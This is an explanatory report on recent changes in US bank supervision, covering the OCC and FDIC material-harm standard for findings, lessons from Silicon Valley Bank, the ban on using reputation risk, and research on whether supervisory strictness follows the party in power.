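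The OCC and FDIC would consider how bad an attack might be, how likely it is, and whether other controls reduce the danger. The daily checks count in the bank's favour, so this weakness would probably be an observation under their rule too. The agencies are more worried about unsupported operating systems and missing security updates, because attackers often exploit these faults and other controls may not make up for them.

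An examiner applying the Horne standard would find it easier to act, because she could say that theft was a possible consequence of an imprudent practice. The bank could still dispute whether a $50 million risk was abnormal for its size.

What examiners may criticise can change as attackers improve. Bowman (2026) told Congress in June that the most advanced AI models had dramatically sped up the discovery of weaknesses in computer systems, including those of banks. The bank could leave the old accounts open for now, but if attacks on such accounts became common, the examiner might have grounds to turn her observation into an MRA.

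### The objections

#### Examiners may act too late

The OCC and FDIC received 36 comments on their proposal. Some opponents argued that once material harm is likely, supervisors often have too little time to prevent it. The agencies replied that the MRA standard requires a lower probability of harm, so examiners can still act before a practice becomes unsafe or unsound.

This answers part of the objection, because examiners can warn the bank early. But a warning may not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed. Under the joint rule, ignoring an MRA is not itself an unsafe or unsound practice. If a bank does nothing, the agency must still show that harm is likely before it can issue an order on that ground.

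Michael Barr, who remained a Fed governor after stepping down as Vice Chair for Supervision in February 2025, made a similar argument in a speech that November. He warned that weaker supervision would make it hard for examiners to act before banks had built up too much risk. He had also opposed the looser rating scale for large banking groups. His warning fits the record of Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners lost months gathering evidence. But those examiners also spent much of their time on technology and vendors, which supports the case for clearer priorities.

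#### Rare but severe harm

Other opponents said the word "likely" would stop examiners from dealing with unlikely risks that could do enormous damage. Some suggested asking what would happen under plausible stress. The agencies kept "likely", saying it struck the right balance between probability, clarity and simplicity.

The Fed's tests have the same difficulty because they set separate minimums for probability and harm. Suppose our example bank has a 2% chance of losing all $7.2 billion of its Tier 1 capital, an expected loss of $144 million. It also has a 50% chance of losing $100 million on something else, an expected loss of $50 million. Neither risk clearly meets both minimums. The first loss is easily large enough, but an examiner may not consider a 2% chance significant.

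The Horne standard refers to "abnormal risk", so it can more easily cover a small chance of disaster. Under the new standards, an examiner worried about such a risk can argue that a severe recession is reasonably foreseeable, point to the danger to the insurance fund, or ask the Fed's leaders for an exception. An exception requires agreement from above, which was one of the things that slowed examiners before 2023.

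Opponents also complained that the joint rule ignores harm to the wider financial system. The agencies accepted that this is not the rule's focus, but argued that the system will be safer if banks deal with their own largest financial risks first. Their argument is reasonable for a loss that stays inside one bank, but less convincing if a bank passes its risks to others and suffers little itself, which one commenter thought large banks might do.

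#### Weak controls as early signs

The OCC and FDIC say their experience does not support critics' view that poor procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies complained that commenters had not demonstrated the link, but published no evidence of their own. They could have helped settle the question by using confidential records, which outsiders cannot see, to compare past MRAs about controls with later losses.

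Another worry is that bankers will improve their financial results by spending less on controls. The agencies replied that they expect banks to operate prudently, and that they can still act if poor controls threaten material harm. Bowman likewise said in a February speech that the Fed's new focus "does not mean neglecting nonfinancial risk", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision*. She added that the Fed would keep issuing findings on risk management where appropriate.

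Under these assurances, an examiner can still criticise controls, but she now has to connect the control to a financial loss. She can often do this for a payment system that handles billions of dollars a day. It is harder when the problem is an independent risk team with too little authority, because the harm depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

#### Large banks may escape more easily

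A loss of $500 million is 7% of Tier 1 capital at our example bank, but less than 0.2% at a bank with $300 billion of Tier 1 capital. Several commenters feared that almost nothing would count as material at the largest banks, while small banks would face criticism over modest sums.

The OCC and FDIC responded by adding more detail about tailoring to the final rule. At larger, riskier or more complex banks, a proportionally smaller harm can be material, and examiners can look at a single business line. A bank with $300 billion of capital could therefore receive an MRA over bad loans in one division, even if the group was in no danger. At a community bank, examiners look at the whole loan portfolio and expect less of managers.

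The agencies refused to publish a table showing how the threshold changes with size, because they thought it would restrict examiners' judgement. They also said examiners should not count harm to a narrow product that is immaterial to the bank. Large banks can therefore still argue that a particular loss is too small to matter. The Fed's capital test does not adjust for size in this way, because a bank with more spare capital must face a larger loss before it ceases to be well capitalised.

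### Would the new standards have helped at Silicon Valley Bank?

The OCC and FDIC say their MRA standard would have let examiners address the risks that led to Silicon Valley Bank's failure. That narrow claim is correct. By 2022, a large rise in interest rates was foreseeable and the bank had broken its own risk limits, so an examiner would have had good grounds for an MRA.

The Fed's test would have worked too. At market prices, the bank's losses had wiped out almost all its equity by the end of 2022, so it was far from well capitalised. The April memo has the advantage of directing examiners to losses that the accounts leave out.

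Timing is a bigger problem for the agencies' claim. The bank bought most of its bonds before rates rose. In 2021 an examiner could easily have calculated that a two-point increase would cost the bank about $12 billion. But she would also have had to show that such a rise was foreseeable or, under the Fed's test, significantly probable. The bank's managers, who were more worried about falling rates, would have disputed that.

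Under the old standards, examiners could already have issued an MRA on interest-rate risk in 2020, when they saw the bank exceed its limit. They gave advice instead, and later told reviewers that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence. The new standards set out more clearly which risks matter, but they also call for examiners to justify each finding more fully. It is hard to know which effect would have been stronger.

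Other findings at the bank would have been harder to issue. In May 2022, supervisors sent urgent findings about serious failings in its board, risk-management programme and internal audit. An examiner would have struggled to estimate the probability and size of the loss from each failing. The Fed might also have relied on the bank's auditors to confirm that it had fixed earlier problems, at least until examiners found the auditors ineffective.

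In the April memo, Guynn and Williams also tell staff not to make banks place collateral with the Fed in advance as a condition of borrowing later. This fits awkwardly with the run on Silicon Valley Bank, which could not borrow enough from the Fed because it had pledged too little collateral beforehand. Bowman does want to encourage banks to pledge collateral early. She told Congress in June that the Fed was working to formally recognise such collateral in its liquidity rules, which would reward banks for placing it in advance without requiring them to do so.

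### The review of open findings

The Fed also applied its new approach to old criticisms. Its review of outstanding MRAs found many about procedures or documentation, and others in which examiners had held smaller banks to practices designed for the largest and most complex ones. Bowman told Congress that these MRAs had distracted banks and examiners from financial risks and discouraged innovation.

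In her July speech *Modernizing financial regulation*, Bowman pointed to the dozens of findings that were open when Silicon Valley Bank failed and concluded that "more findings do not equal better supervision".

Bowman's testimony did not include the number of MRAs that staff closed or reduced, or the share that concerned paperwork. Because MRAs are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether staff removed only trivial findings. A fall in the number of open MRAs after the review is therefore weak evidence of whether banks became safer.

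In May 2026 the agencies and the state regulators also proposed tying CAMELS ratings more closely to banks' measurable financial condition.

### Fewer staff and a new structure

In October 2025, the Fed told staff that it would cut its supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30%, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. Most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so this was not a 30% cut in examiners. But the Washington staff review difficult cases and compare banks. A smaller division might make decisions faster because fewer people have to agree, or more slowly because each person has more work.

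Campbell (2026) reported that the Fed had settled on a new structure for the division by June 2026. According to Berry, the five supervisory regions the Fed announced in October will follow state lines.

### What the changes may save

The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and take fewer enforcement actions under the joint rule. It estimates that the banks it supervises will probably save more than $100 million a year, though it says a precise figure would be hard to calculate. Much of the saving would come from spending less on staff time, new technology and consultants, who can charge up to $1,200 an hour. The FDIC also expects savings but lacked the data to estimate them.

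Both agencies acknowledge that examiners might notice some risks later, which could lead to larger losses or even failures. They think this is unlikely, because examiners will concentrate on the most dangerous risks. The OCC adds that the overall effect will depend on its own policies and on how bank managers respond.

The rule's possible effect on bank failures matters far more than what banks save on paperwork. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, or about 160 years of savings at $100 million a year. Making one such failure even slightly more or less likely could therefore outweigh the savings. The agencies did not estimate this effect, which would have been hard with so few large failures to study.

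### The December 2026 hearing

Bowman, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould and FDIC Chairman Travis Hill appeared before the House Financial Services Committee on 1 December 2026 (Committee Democrats, *Oversight of Prudential Regulators*). The joint rule had been in force for a month.

Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the regulators of "laying off bank examiners" and "rolling back guardrails" at a time of serious cyberattacks. She gave no figures for the layoffs in her opening statement, published in House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *The American People Sent a Clear Message to Congress* (2026). She told the regulators to reverse their agenda and promised that the committee would change course in January, after her party's victory in the midterm elections.

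## Why was reputation risk removed from supervision?

On 30 October 2025, the OCC and FDIC proposed both their material-harm standards and a ban on examiners criticising banks over reputation risk. The agencies considered the concept too subjective and saw no evidence that it helped prevent bank failures. They also thought officials could use it to push banks away from lawful customers the officials disliked, a complaint that went back more than a decade.

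### Where the concept came from

In the 1990s the agencies began to organise examinations around types of risk. The OCC's 1995 programme covered nine types, including credit, liquidity and reputation risk, according to *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, the rule the OCC and FDIC completed in 2026. The FDIC added the term "reputation risk" to its manuals in the same decade. The Fed's 1995 instructions described reputation risk as the chance that bad publicity, true or not, would cause a bank to lose customers or revenue, or to incur legal fees.

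Considering reputation risk was reasonable because banks depend on trust, but examiners had no agreed way to measure it. Suppose a bank provides an account to a licensed payday lender that obeys the law and borrows nothing from the bank. An examiner who dislikes payday lending has no financial or legal ground to object, but she can still tell the bank's managers that the account creates reputation risk and ask whether it is worth keeping. The managers can't prove her wrong, and closing one account is easier than arguing with the agency that rates the bank. The lender may never learn why it lost the account, because the examiner's conversation with the bank is confidential.

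According to the OCC's records, about a fifth of its MRAs from 2018 to 2022 listed reputation risk, with little difference between the Trump and Biden administrations. But no more than about 2% in any year listed it as the primary concern. These figures leave out spoken remarks like the one in the example.

### Operation Choke Point

The Justice Department began Operation Choke Point in 2013. Fraudsters who take money from people's accounts need a bank to process the payments, so the department investigated banks and payment companies, sending them more than 50 subpoenas. In January 2014, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by merchants whose payments it handled.

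The dispute spread to bank supervisors partly because of a 2011 FDIC article. It listed types of merchants that the FDIC associated with high-risk activity, including payday lenders and ammunition sellers alongside Ponzi schemes. In May 2014, Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee accused the government of choking off legitimate businesses. The FDIC withdrew the list that July.

The FDIC's inspector general reported in 2015 that only a few FDIC staff had dealt with the Justice Department over the operation, and that they had not influenced its direction. The inspector general found no evidence that examiners had used the list to target banks. But some bankers had taken the list to mean that the FDIC wanted them to avoid the merchants on it, especially payday lenders.

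Other evidence was more damaging. Emails the House committee published showed that some FDIC officials personally detested payday lending. In 2016 the inspector general reported that FDIC officials had pushed banks to give up refund anticipation loans (advances on a customer's tax refund), although no law banned the loans. The Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that Choke Point was over. In 2019 the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders and acknowledged that some employees had acted against its policies.

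These records establish that some officials pressed banks to leave lawful businesses, but not how many customers lost accounts as a result, or that the bank supervisors had a common plan. The government's descriptions of this pressure also differ. President Trump's 2025 order on fair banking calls Choke Point "well-documented and systemic". The OCC and FDIC quote that description in their 2026 rule, but the OCC's economic analysis in the same document refers to "isolated episodes" in which regulators "allegedly" pressured banks.

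The OCC also cites a 2025 study by Kunal Sachdeva and three colleagues, who found that the targeted banks may have cut lending to controversial firms or dropped them as customers. The firms found credit on similar terms at other banks. The OCC points out that the firms still had to search for it, and that they might have suffered more if officials had pressed a larger share of banks.

### The crypto pause letters

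Between March 2022 and May 2023, the FDIC sent letters asking banks to pause or not expand crypto activities. Many of the letters concerned proposed services, such as letting customers buy bitcoin through an app. In October 2023 the FDIC's inspector general criticised the agency for not setting a timetable for reviewing the banks' answers. A bank could therefore pause a product without knowing when, or whether, it could resume.

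The letters became public in December 2024, after a research firm working for the crypto exchange Coinbase sued for them. Travis Hill became the FDIC's acting chairman the following month and released many more documents in February 2025. He said banks that wanted to offer crypto services had almost always met resistance, including repeated questions and months of silence.

The documents show delay and discouragement, but people still disagree about the motive. In 2025, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee alleged that the Biden administration had muddled the standards to keep banks away from crypto, according to American Banker's *Bank regulators testify in House*. But the FDIC had ordinary reasons for caution. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Silvergate Bank lost about two-thirds of its deposits from crypto customers within the quarter and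 announced in March 2023 that it would close.

The letters mostly raised questions about safety, consumer protection and which filings the FDIC would require. They did not depend on reputation risk, so banning its use might not have prevented them.

### How the agencies removed it

The OCC was the first to stop examining banks for reputation risk, in March 2025, under Acting Comptroller Rodney Hood. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Jonathan Gould, then the nominee for Comptroller, agreed with the decision and thought regulators too often used reputation risk "as a pretext for other motives". The FDIC also stopped examining for it early that year, and the Fed announced on 23 June that it would do the same.

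On 7 August 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It required the regulators to remove reputation risk from their guidance and manuals within 180 days, and to look for banks that had turned customers away because of their politics, religion or lawful business.

The OCC and FDIC adopted their joint rule on 7 April 2026. It appeared in the Federal Register (2026) three days later and took effect on 9 June. The OCC explained that its 2025 announcement had not been legally binding, so only the rule legally removed reputation risk from supervision.

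The Fed proposed a similar rule on 23 February 2026. In a statement, Bowman argued that regulators "should not direct the allocation of credit" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The public had until 27 April to comment, according to *OCC and FDIC Codify the Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk* (2026), a summary by the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine. The firm expected the Fed's final text to resemble the other agencies'.

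The Fed does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December. In June, the three agencies deleted the term "reputation risk" from 15 joint guidance documents, and their announcement still listed the Fed's rule as a proposal (Mondo Visione, *US Federal Bank Agencies Remove Additional References to Reputation Risk*, 2026). On 1 December, Gould told Congress that each agency had moved to prohibit the practice, and he supported a bill to make the ban permanent (EconoTimes, *Gould Asks Congress to Consider Three Changes to U.S. Bank Oversight*). For now, Fed examiners follow the 2025 announcement.

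### What the rule forbids

The OCC and FDIC define reputation risk as the risk that a bank's action, or failure to act, could harm the public's view of it for reasons "not clearly and directly related" to its finances or operations. The definition applies whatever name an examiner gives the risk. Under the rule, officials at the two agencies may not:

- criticise a bank or take any adverse action against it because of reputation risk;
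- encourage a bank to drop, refuse, accept or change its terms for a customer or supplier for that reason;
- encourage a bank to do any of these things because of someone's political, social, cultural or religious views or protected speech, or solely because the person is in a lawful but politically disfavoured business;
- act against a bank in order to punish or discourage lawful activities of these kinds.

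"Adverse action" includes a lower rating, a refused licence, a higher capital requirement and negative spoken feedback, so the payday lender's examiner could no longer make her remark.

An examiner could still raise ordinary risks. If a bank had lent half its capital to payday lenders, she could criticise the concentration, even if the bank then lent less to the industry. Examiners can still enforce sanctions and the laws against money laundering, but not as a pretext for acting on reputation risk. To detect a pretext, the agencies say they will look for poorly supported claims and different treatment of similar banks. They will be judging their own staff's intent, which one commenter warned would be hard to prove.

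### When a scandal drives depositors away

Suppose a bank has $20 billion of deposits and $4 billion of cash and easily sold assets. A newspaper reports that the bank finances private prisons, which are lawful but unpopular. Customers withdraw $5 billion in protest, leaving it $1 billion short.

Even if an examiner had foreseen the protest, she could not have told the bank to drop the prison company, because the customers' anger had nothing to do with the bank's finances or operations and was therefore a reputation risk. She could still have criticised the bank for being unable to survive the loss of a quarter of its deposits, whatever the cause.

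Once customers start withdrawing their money, the examiner can tell the bank to raise cash. Other customers may now withdraw too because they fear the bank will run out. The agencies say examiners may respond to that fear because it concerns the bank's financial condition. She probably still can't tell the bank to end the prison loans, even if that would calm the protesters.

Many other scandals fall outside the definition of reputation risk. If employees opened accounts without customers' permission, an examiner could act, because the agencies treat fraud as an operational and financial matter. The agencies added the word "operational" to the final definition to exclude fears that a cyberattack or natural disaster might interrupt a bank's services.

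The boundary therefore works fairly well when the danger is a shortage of cash, but less well for legal, profitable practices that customers resent, such as high fees. Customers might eventually leave or sue, but the examiner has no violation to cite and no financial weakness to measure.

### The evidence on bank failures

The OCC tested whether its examiners' ratings for reputation risk had helped to predict which banks would fail. It found that they added no predictive value beyond the banks' CAMELS ratings, although some of its ratings for financial risks did. Matters requiring attention (MRAs) that mentioned reputation risk also had no predictive value.

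This is better evidence than the agencies offered for some of their other changes, but it has limits. An examiner worried about a scandal might already have lowered the bank's CAMELS score for management. If a warning led a bank to fix its problem, the warning was useful even though no failure followed. The OCC conceded that no such analysis "could completely assuage" concerns about safety.

The OCC also used software to score how subjective its examiners' writing was, from 0 to 1. MRAs that mentioned reputation averaged 0.43, and the others averaged 0.33. The software scores only word choice, so it can't show whether the examiners' judgements were biased or wrong. A stronger argument is that neither the agencies nor the banks could explain how to measure reputation risk. One commenter insisted that it could be measured but did not propose a workable method.

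### What critics fear losing

The campaign group Public Citizen opposed the rule, arguing in its *Comment on Proposed Rule* that examiners should be free to consider all risks to a bank. Other critics cited the runs of 2023 as proof that a damaged reputation can destroy a bank. Hill (2026), in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on the Final Rule*, granted that many institutions have failed after losing the public's confidence. But he thought examiners gained little by considering reputation apart from ordinary risks such as credit risk.

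Hill's argument fits the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Customers withdrew their money because they doubted the bank's finances, and examiners may still act on such doubts. But the agencies' claim that reputation risk has never been the main cause of a bank's troubles is partly true by definition, because their definition of reputation risk excludes loss of confidence in a bank's finances. The Fed's 1995 description did not exclude it.

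Critics also worried that supervisors would lose an early warning of fraud, discrimination and predatory sales. The agencies replied that these remain illegal and that examiners will have more time to look for them. But examiners can now issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) on legal grounds only if there is an actual violation. Previously, an examiner might have used reputation risk to object to a practice that was heading towards a violation.

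The rule may change less than either side expects. The OCC said the total number of MRAs might not fall, because most of those that mentioned reputation risk also raised other concerns. The FDIC expected the rule to have no substantial economic effect.

### Political direction

The agencies dropped reputation risk months before Trump's order, but the new administration had just put their leaders in charge. Gould (2026) later described the proposed rule to the Senate alongside his work to carry out the order. Politicians who believed their opponents had abused this discretionary tool used their control of the agencies to remove it.

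Reputation risk was removed partly because people harmed by its use had few remedies outside politics. Customers rarely knew that an examiner had spoken to their bank, and they couldn't appeal. Banks had little reason to fight for a single customer. Payday lenders did sue, but their case took five years to settle. Complaining to politicians was easier, and many affected industries, such as firearms and coal, had Republican allies.

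The rule has a political origin, but it restricts regulators appointed by either party. For example, it also prevents Trump's appointees from pressing a bank to drop an abortion-rights group. Some commenters said the agencies had not proved that reputation risk caused account closures. The agencies answered that the potential for misuse was reason enough to remove reputation risk from supervision, an argument that applies whichever party is in power.

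The OCC's treatment of banks' own policies is harder to defend as neutral. The rule restricts only the agencies, which rejected requests to extend it to banks' own choices. But in October 2026 the OCC criticised the nine largest national banks for their reputation risk policies, in a review carried out under Trump's order. It found that many had restricted finance for coal, and that one had refused to help a firearms business sell shares to the public, according to its release *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026). Gould presented the findings beside Republican congressman Andy Barr about three weeks before the midterm elections. Experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) saw political motives in the review and said reputation risk was real.

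The OCC has a legal duty to promote fair access to banking, so it can justify examining why banks refuse customers. Its own rule forbids it to push a bank to accept a customer because of the customer's politics. But a bank that wants to stop lending to a coal company now has to consider how its supervisor will react, much as banks that served payday lenders did in 2013.

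## Does strictness follow the party in power?

The evidence is mixed on the common belief that bank supervisors are stricter under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. Supervision tightened under Barack Obama, loosened under Donald Trump, and loosened again after Trump returned in 2025. But the best public data show no recovery in enforcement under Joe Biden, and in the 1990s strictness moved in the opposite direction from the one this belief predicts.

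### How to measure strictness

A good measure of strictness has to separate how supervisors behave from how healthy banks are. Examiners who downgrade 100 banks in a boom and 300 in a recession are no stricter than before if three times as many banks are in poor condition. Researchers can use four main kinds of evidence, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
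|---|---|---|
| Public enforcement actions | How often agencies take their most serious steps | Private findings and agreements, and changes in the number and health of banks |
| Open matters requiring attention (MRAs) | Use of the main private tool | Whether examiners are issuing more findings or closing old ones more slowly |
| Ratings compared with banks' finances | How harshly examiners judge similar banks | Weaknesses that don't appear in the accounts, and what supervisors do after the rating |
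| Examiner hours | How much attention banks get | What examiners do about the problems they find |

Comparing ratings with finances comes closest to measuring strictness, but few outsiders can see the ratings, so most public debate relies on enforcement actions.

The measures can also disagree. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiner hours fell sharply while the overall rating stayed the same.

### Public enforcement since 2015

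In July 2026, Aaron Klein and Cameron Connell of Brookings published a count of formal enforcement actions from 2015 to 2025, drawn from the public lists of the three federal banking agencies. They started in 2015 because by then the agencies had largely finished punishing misconduct from before the financial crisis.

Klein and Connell averaged the yearly numbers over each agency head's term. Until Trump's second term, these heads served fixed terms that did not match the president's. They also divided the data by president, which did not change the result.

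All three agencies took fewer enforcement actions a year under Biden's appointees than under their immediate predecessors. If strictness followed the party in power, enforcement would have fallen under Trump's first-term appointees and risen under Biden's. The Fed's yearly average has fallen by more than 58% since the term of Daniel Tarullo, who led its supervision in practice until 2017. Klein and Connell compare this pattern to a ratchet, because enforcement drops and then stays low or drops further.

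They also compared the years before and after the Covid-19 pandemic. The first columns below show the yearly averages they used, as Banking Dive reported them. The last two columns adjust for the falling number of banks.

| Agency | Actions a year, 2017–2019 | Actions a year, 2023–2025 | Change | Change per bank, first method | Change per bank, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 81 | 42 | −48% | −38% | −42% |
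| FDIC | 168 | 126 | −25% | +9% | −6% |
| OCC | 91 | 95 | +4% | +63% | +36% |
| All three | 341 | 263 | −23% | +10% | −5% |

From the end of 2015 to the end of 2025, the number of banks supervised by the Fed fell by 16%, by the FDIC 31% and by the OCC 36%. The first method adjusts the change in actions for this whole decline. For example, the FDIC took 75% as many actions as before but supervised 69% as many banks, so its actions per bank rose by about 9% (0.75 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1.09).

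This adjusts too much, because the decline in the number of banks covers ten years, but the midpoints of the two enforcement periods are only six years apart. The second method is fairer, though still approximate. It assumes that each agency lost banks at a steady rate and counts only six years of the decline.

On this basis, enforcement per bank hardly changed across the three agencies combined. The FDIC's rate was roughly flat, the OCC took more actions per bank, and the Fed took far fewer. The general decline that Klein and Connell describe is therefore mostly due to bank mergers and the drop in enforcement at the Fed.

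Dividing by the number of banks may not be right. If ten banks merge into five, the same loans and deposits remain. Klein and Connell are unsure whether the number of banks or their total assets matters more. The number of banks is an especially poor guide for the Fed, which also supervises holding companies.

#### How strong is the evidence against a pendulum?

The evidence is fairly strong for the Fed, which lost the fewest banks but had the largest drop in enforcement, and the drop continued under a Democratic appointee. The evidence is weaker for the other two agencies. Klein and Connell's averages for each agency head are raw counts, so enforcement per bank could have risen even when the average fell slightly from one head to the next.

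The OCC's increase comes almost entirely from a spike in 2024, for which Klein and Connell found no clear cause. The increase might seem to support the common belief, because two of the three later years were under Biden. But the crisis of 2023 could explain the spike just as well as party, since the OCC's tougher policy on persistently weak banks followed that year's failures. The number fell back in 2025.

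The results are also harder to interpret because an agency head may sign orders that began with examinations under a predecessor, and the data include only one year of Trump's second term. The figures exclude confidential findings, so supervision could have become stricter in private under Biden's appointees while public orders declined.

Klein and Connell think the Fed has probably become more lenient, because they doubt that its banks suddenly began to behave much better than the FDIC's. Both agencies supervise state-chartered banks, most of them fairly small. Klein and Connell also wonder whether lax supervision helps the Fed attract banks, though they have no direct evidence of this. The gap between the two agencies is hard to explain by party, since appointees of both parties led each of them during these years.

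### What ratings showed in earlier decades

Researchers with access to confidential ratings have tested earlier periods more directly. From 1989 to 1992, US banks' lending to businesses fell by about 23% after adjusting for inflation, and some economists and journalists partly blamed tougher examiners. *Did U.S. Bank Supervisors Get Tougher During the Credit Crunch?* (Berger, Kyle and Scalise, 2000) tested that explanation using examination records from 1986 to 1998.

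They built a statistical model to predict each bank's rating from the information its examiners would have had, including the bank's capital, bad loans and profits, how these were changing, how the bank ranked among its peers, and the state of the local economy. If banks with the same figures received worse ratings in 1990 than in 1987, examiners had probably become stricter.

Examiners were slightly stricter from 1989 to 1992 and slightly more lenient from 1993 to 1998. These changes affected the ratings of about 3% of banks and the grades of at most 1% of loans.

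Average ratings improved slightly during the credit crunch, which gives a misleading picture of how strict supervisors were. The agencies examined about 70% of banks a year in that period, up from 49% before it. They had tended to examine weak banks first, so the additional banks were probably healthier and raised the average. When Berger and colleagues compared each bank with its own previous examination, downgrades slightly outnumbered upgrades during the crunch.

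Party does not explain these changes. Examiners became stricter under George H. W. Bush, a Republican, and more lenient under Bill Clinton, a Democrat. In March 1993, seven weeks after Clinton took office, the agencies announced a joint programme to make banks more willing to lend. They cut paperwork and made examiners' decisions easier to appeal. They also let sound banks make some small business loans with minimal documentation, and told examiners not to criticise the banks for doing so. Michelle Bowman made a similar case against findings on paperwork 33 years later.

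The programme suggests that a new administration can change supervision quickly, but in this case a Democratic administration loosened it. Clinton's arrival can't fully explain the loosening, because upgrades had already begun to outnumber downgrades in 1992.

*Estimating Changes in Supervisory Standards and Their Economic Effects* (Bassett, Lee and Spiller, 2012) studied ratings from 1991 to 2011, a period with two presidents from each party. It found that standards stayed roughly constant, though examiners were somewhat stricter than average in the early 1990s and in 2008, both times of financial strain.

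They also questioned the earlier method, which treated a year of unusually low ratings as a year of strict supervision. In a recession, an examiner may give a bank a lower rating because she expects more of its borrowers to default, even if its accounts look the same. In a later version of the paper, Bassett and colleagues (2013) cited the economist Stephen Cecchetti, who had found that Berger's estimates rose and fell with the national economy. When they adjusted for the state of the economy, supervisors in the early 1990s looked less strict.

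Whether this reaction counts as strictness depends partly on the definition. A banker whose accounts have not changed will feel that the examiner has become harsher, but the examiner may be forecasting accurately. Under either definition, ratings in these decades responded to the economy, and neither study found that they became harsher under Democrats.

Bassett and colleagues left out banks owned by the 25 largest holding companies because ordinary accounts cannot describe such complex businesses well. The remaining banks made about 40% of the industry's loans. Supervision of the largest banks, which attract the most political attention, may have changed more.

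Strictness can also differ between agencies at the same time. Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* studied banks that federal and state examiners took turns examining on a schedule set by law. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did.

### Other kinds of political influence

Politicians can influence supervision without a change of president. *Does political influence distort banking regulation?* (Papadimitri, Pasiouras and colleagues, 2021) used data from 2000 to 2015 to compare banks in the home states of the chairs of the main House and Senate banking committees with banks elsewhere.

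In an average quarter, a bank had a 0.5% chance of receiving a severe formal action, such as an order to stop a practice. That chance was 0.1 percentage points (almost 20%) lower if a committee chair came from the bank's state. The chairs included members of both parties. The effect was clear only when the chairs were older than average, which Papadimitri and colleagues took as a sign that experienced politicians have more influence.

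Only seven states had a chair during these years, so temporary conditions in those states could account for some of the difference. The study also provides little evidence about the Fed, which took only 56 severe actions in the sample, two of them in a chair's home state.

Lobbying appears to have a larger effect. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2015) compared banks that lobbied with banks that did not, using data from 1999 to 2012. In a later summary for the Cato Institute, Lambert estimated that lobbying made a severe action 44.7% less likely. The effect held at all three agencies but was strongest at the OCC.

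Lambert found that banks that lobby took more risk than others, and in his later summary they also earned much lower returns. This fits better with favourable treatment than with the innocent explanation, which is that lobbyists give regulators useful information about a bank's condition and so help it avoid an action it does not deserve. If that were the explanation, banks that lobby should be at least as sound as others. Lambert could not rule out, though, that information played some part.

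The timing of elections can also affect supervision. *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability*, a working paper on the early twentieth-century Progressive Era, examined what happened when state governors gained control of formerly independent bank regulators. After the change, fewer of the banks those regulators oversaw failed during campaigns for governor. National banks, which governors did not control, showed no such decline. Officials seem to have delayed closing weak banks until after the vote, which a governor of either party would have had reason to want.

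#### Partisan leaders and stable staff

In *The Partisanship of Financial Regulators*, Engelberg, Henriksson and colleagues measured how often regulators from 1930 to 2019 used phrases that one party in Congress uses more than the other, such as "red tape" and "climate change". By this measure, Fed governors stayed relatively nonpartisan throughout.

Partisanship at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, reached a record in the 2010s as more partisan commissioners replaced less partisan ones. Dissenting votes at the SEC also increased and tended to follow party lines, according to Miller's (2023) summary for Washington University in St. Louis.

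The result for the Fed is reassuring but limited. Governors' language is only indirect evidence of how examiners treat banks, and the data end before Michael Barr and Bowman led the Fed's supervision.

Leaders also depend on career staff, who usually stay when the president changes. *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* (Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura, 2026) examines about 4,500 SEC attorneys between 1996 and 2023. Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one and had a majority under every president.

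In SEC enforcement cases, the identity of the supervising attorney explained 18–28% of the variation in financial penalties, after allowing for the features of the case. The SEC's chair and the regional office together explained only 6–9%. Fed examiners may have less freedom than these attorneys, because they usually seek agreement from several layers of colleagues. But if bank supervisors resemble these attorneys at all, a new leader's priorities will affect individual decisions slowly and unevenly.

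### Do crises and booms explain it better?

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that financial regulation tightens after a crisis and then loosens, a pattern he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a crash, public anger helps reformers pass strict laws. The public then loses interest, and regulators implement the laws hesitantly and enforce them weakly. Finally, Congress weakens the laws themselves.

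Coffee attributes this to how well each side can organise. Banks are few and rich, and each has a lot to gain from looser rules. The people who would suffer in the next crisis are many and scattered, and most do not know that they are at risk. A crisis gives politicians a reason to organise them, but only for a while. Even groups that usually speak for investors may side with the banks, because limits on risky lending can also reduce credit and jobs.

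Coffee's later essay, *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), dates the retreat after the 2008 crisis to 2012. That year Congress passed the JOBS Act, which eased the rules for companies raising money from investors. Obama was still president, so Trump's election cannot have started the retreat.

Coffee still thinks parties matter. A single party can control Congress, so the United States can pass reforms and undo them quickly. In the European Union, no single party or election can change the direction of the whole system, so passing reforms and undoing them both take longer.

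Coffee's theory fits the broad history, but it is hard to disprove because the cycle has no fixed length. The US securities and banking laws of the 1930s lasted about 50 years before they were seriously weakened, while Dodd-Frank lasted only a few. Coffee also writes mainly about laws and rules, and supervision can tighten while Congress is loosening the rules. Supervisors were still getting tougher on leveraged lending in 2013 and 2014, after the retreat he describes had begun.

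Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, tested a similar idea on ten famous booms and busts. The New Republic reported that they range from England's stock market crash of 1720 to the 2008 crisis, and include cases from Japan, South Korea, Ireland, Spain and Sweden. Dagher found that governments tended to loosen regulation during the booms, which encouraged more risk-taking, and then tightened it after the crash.

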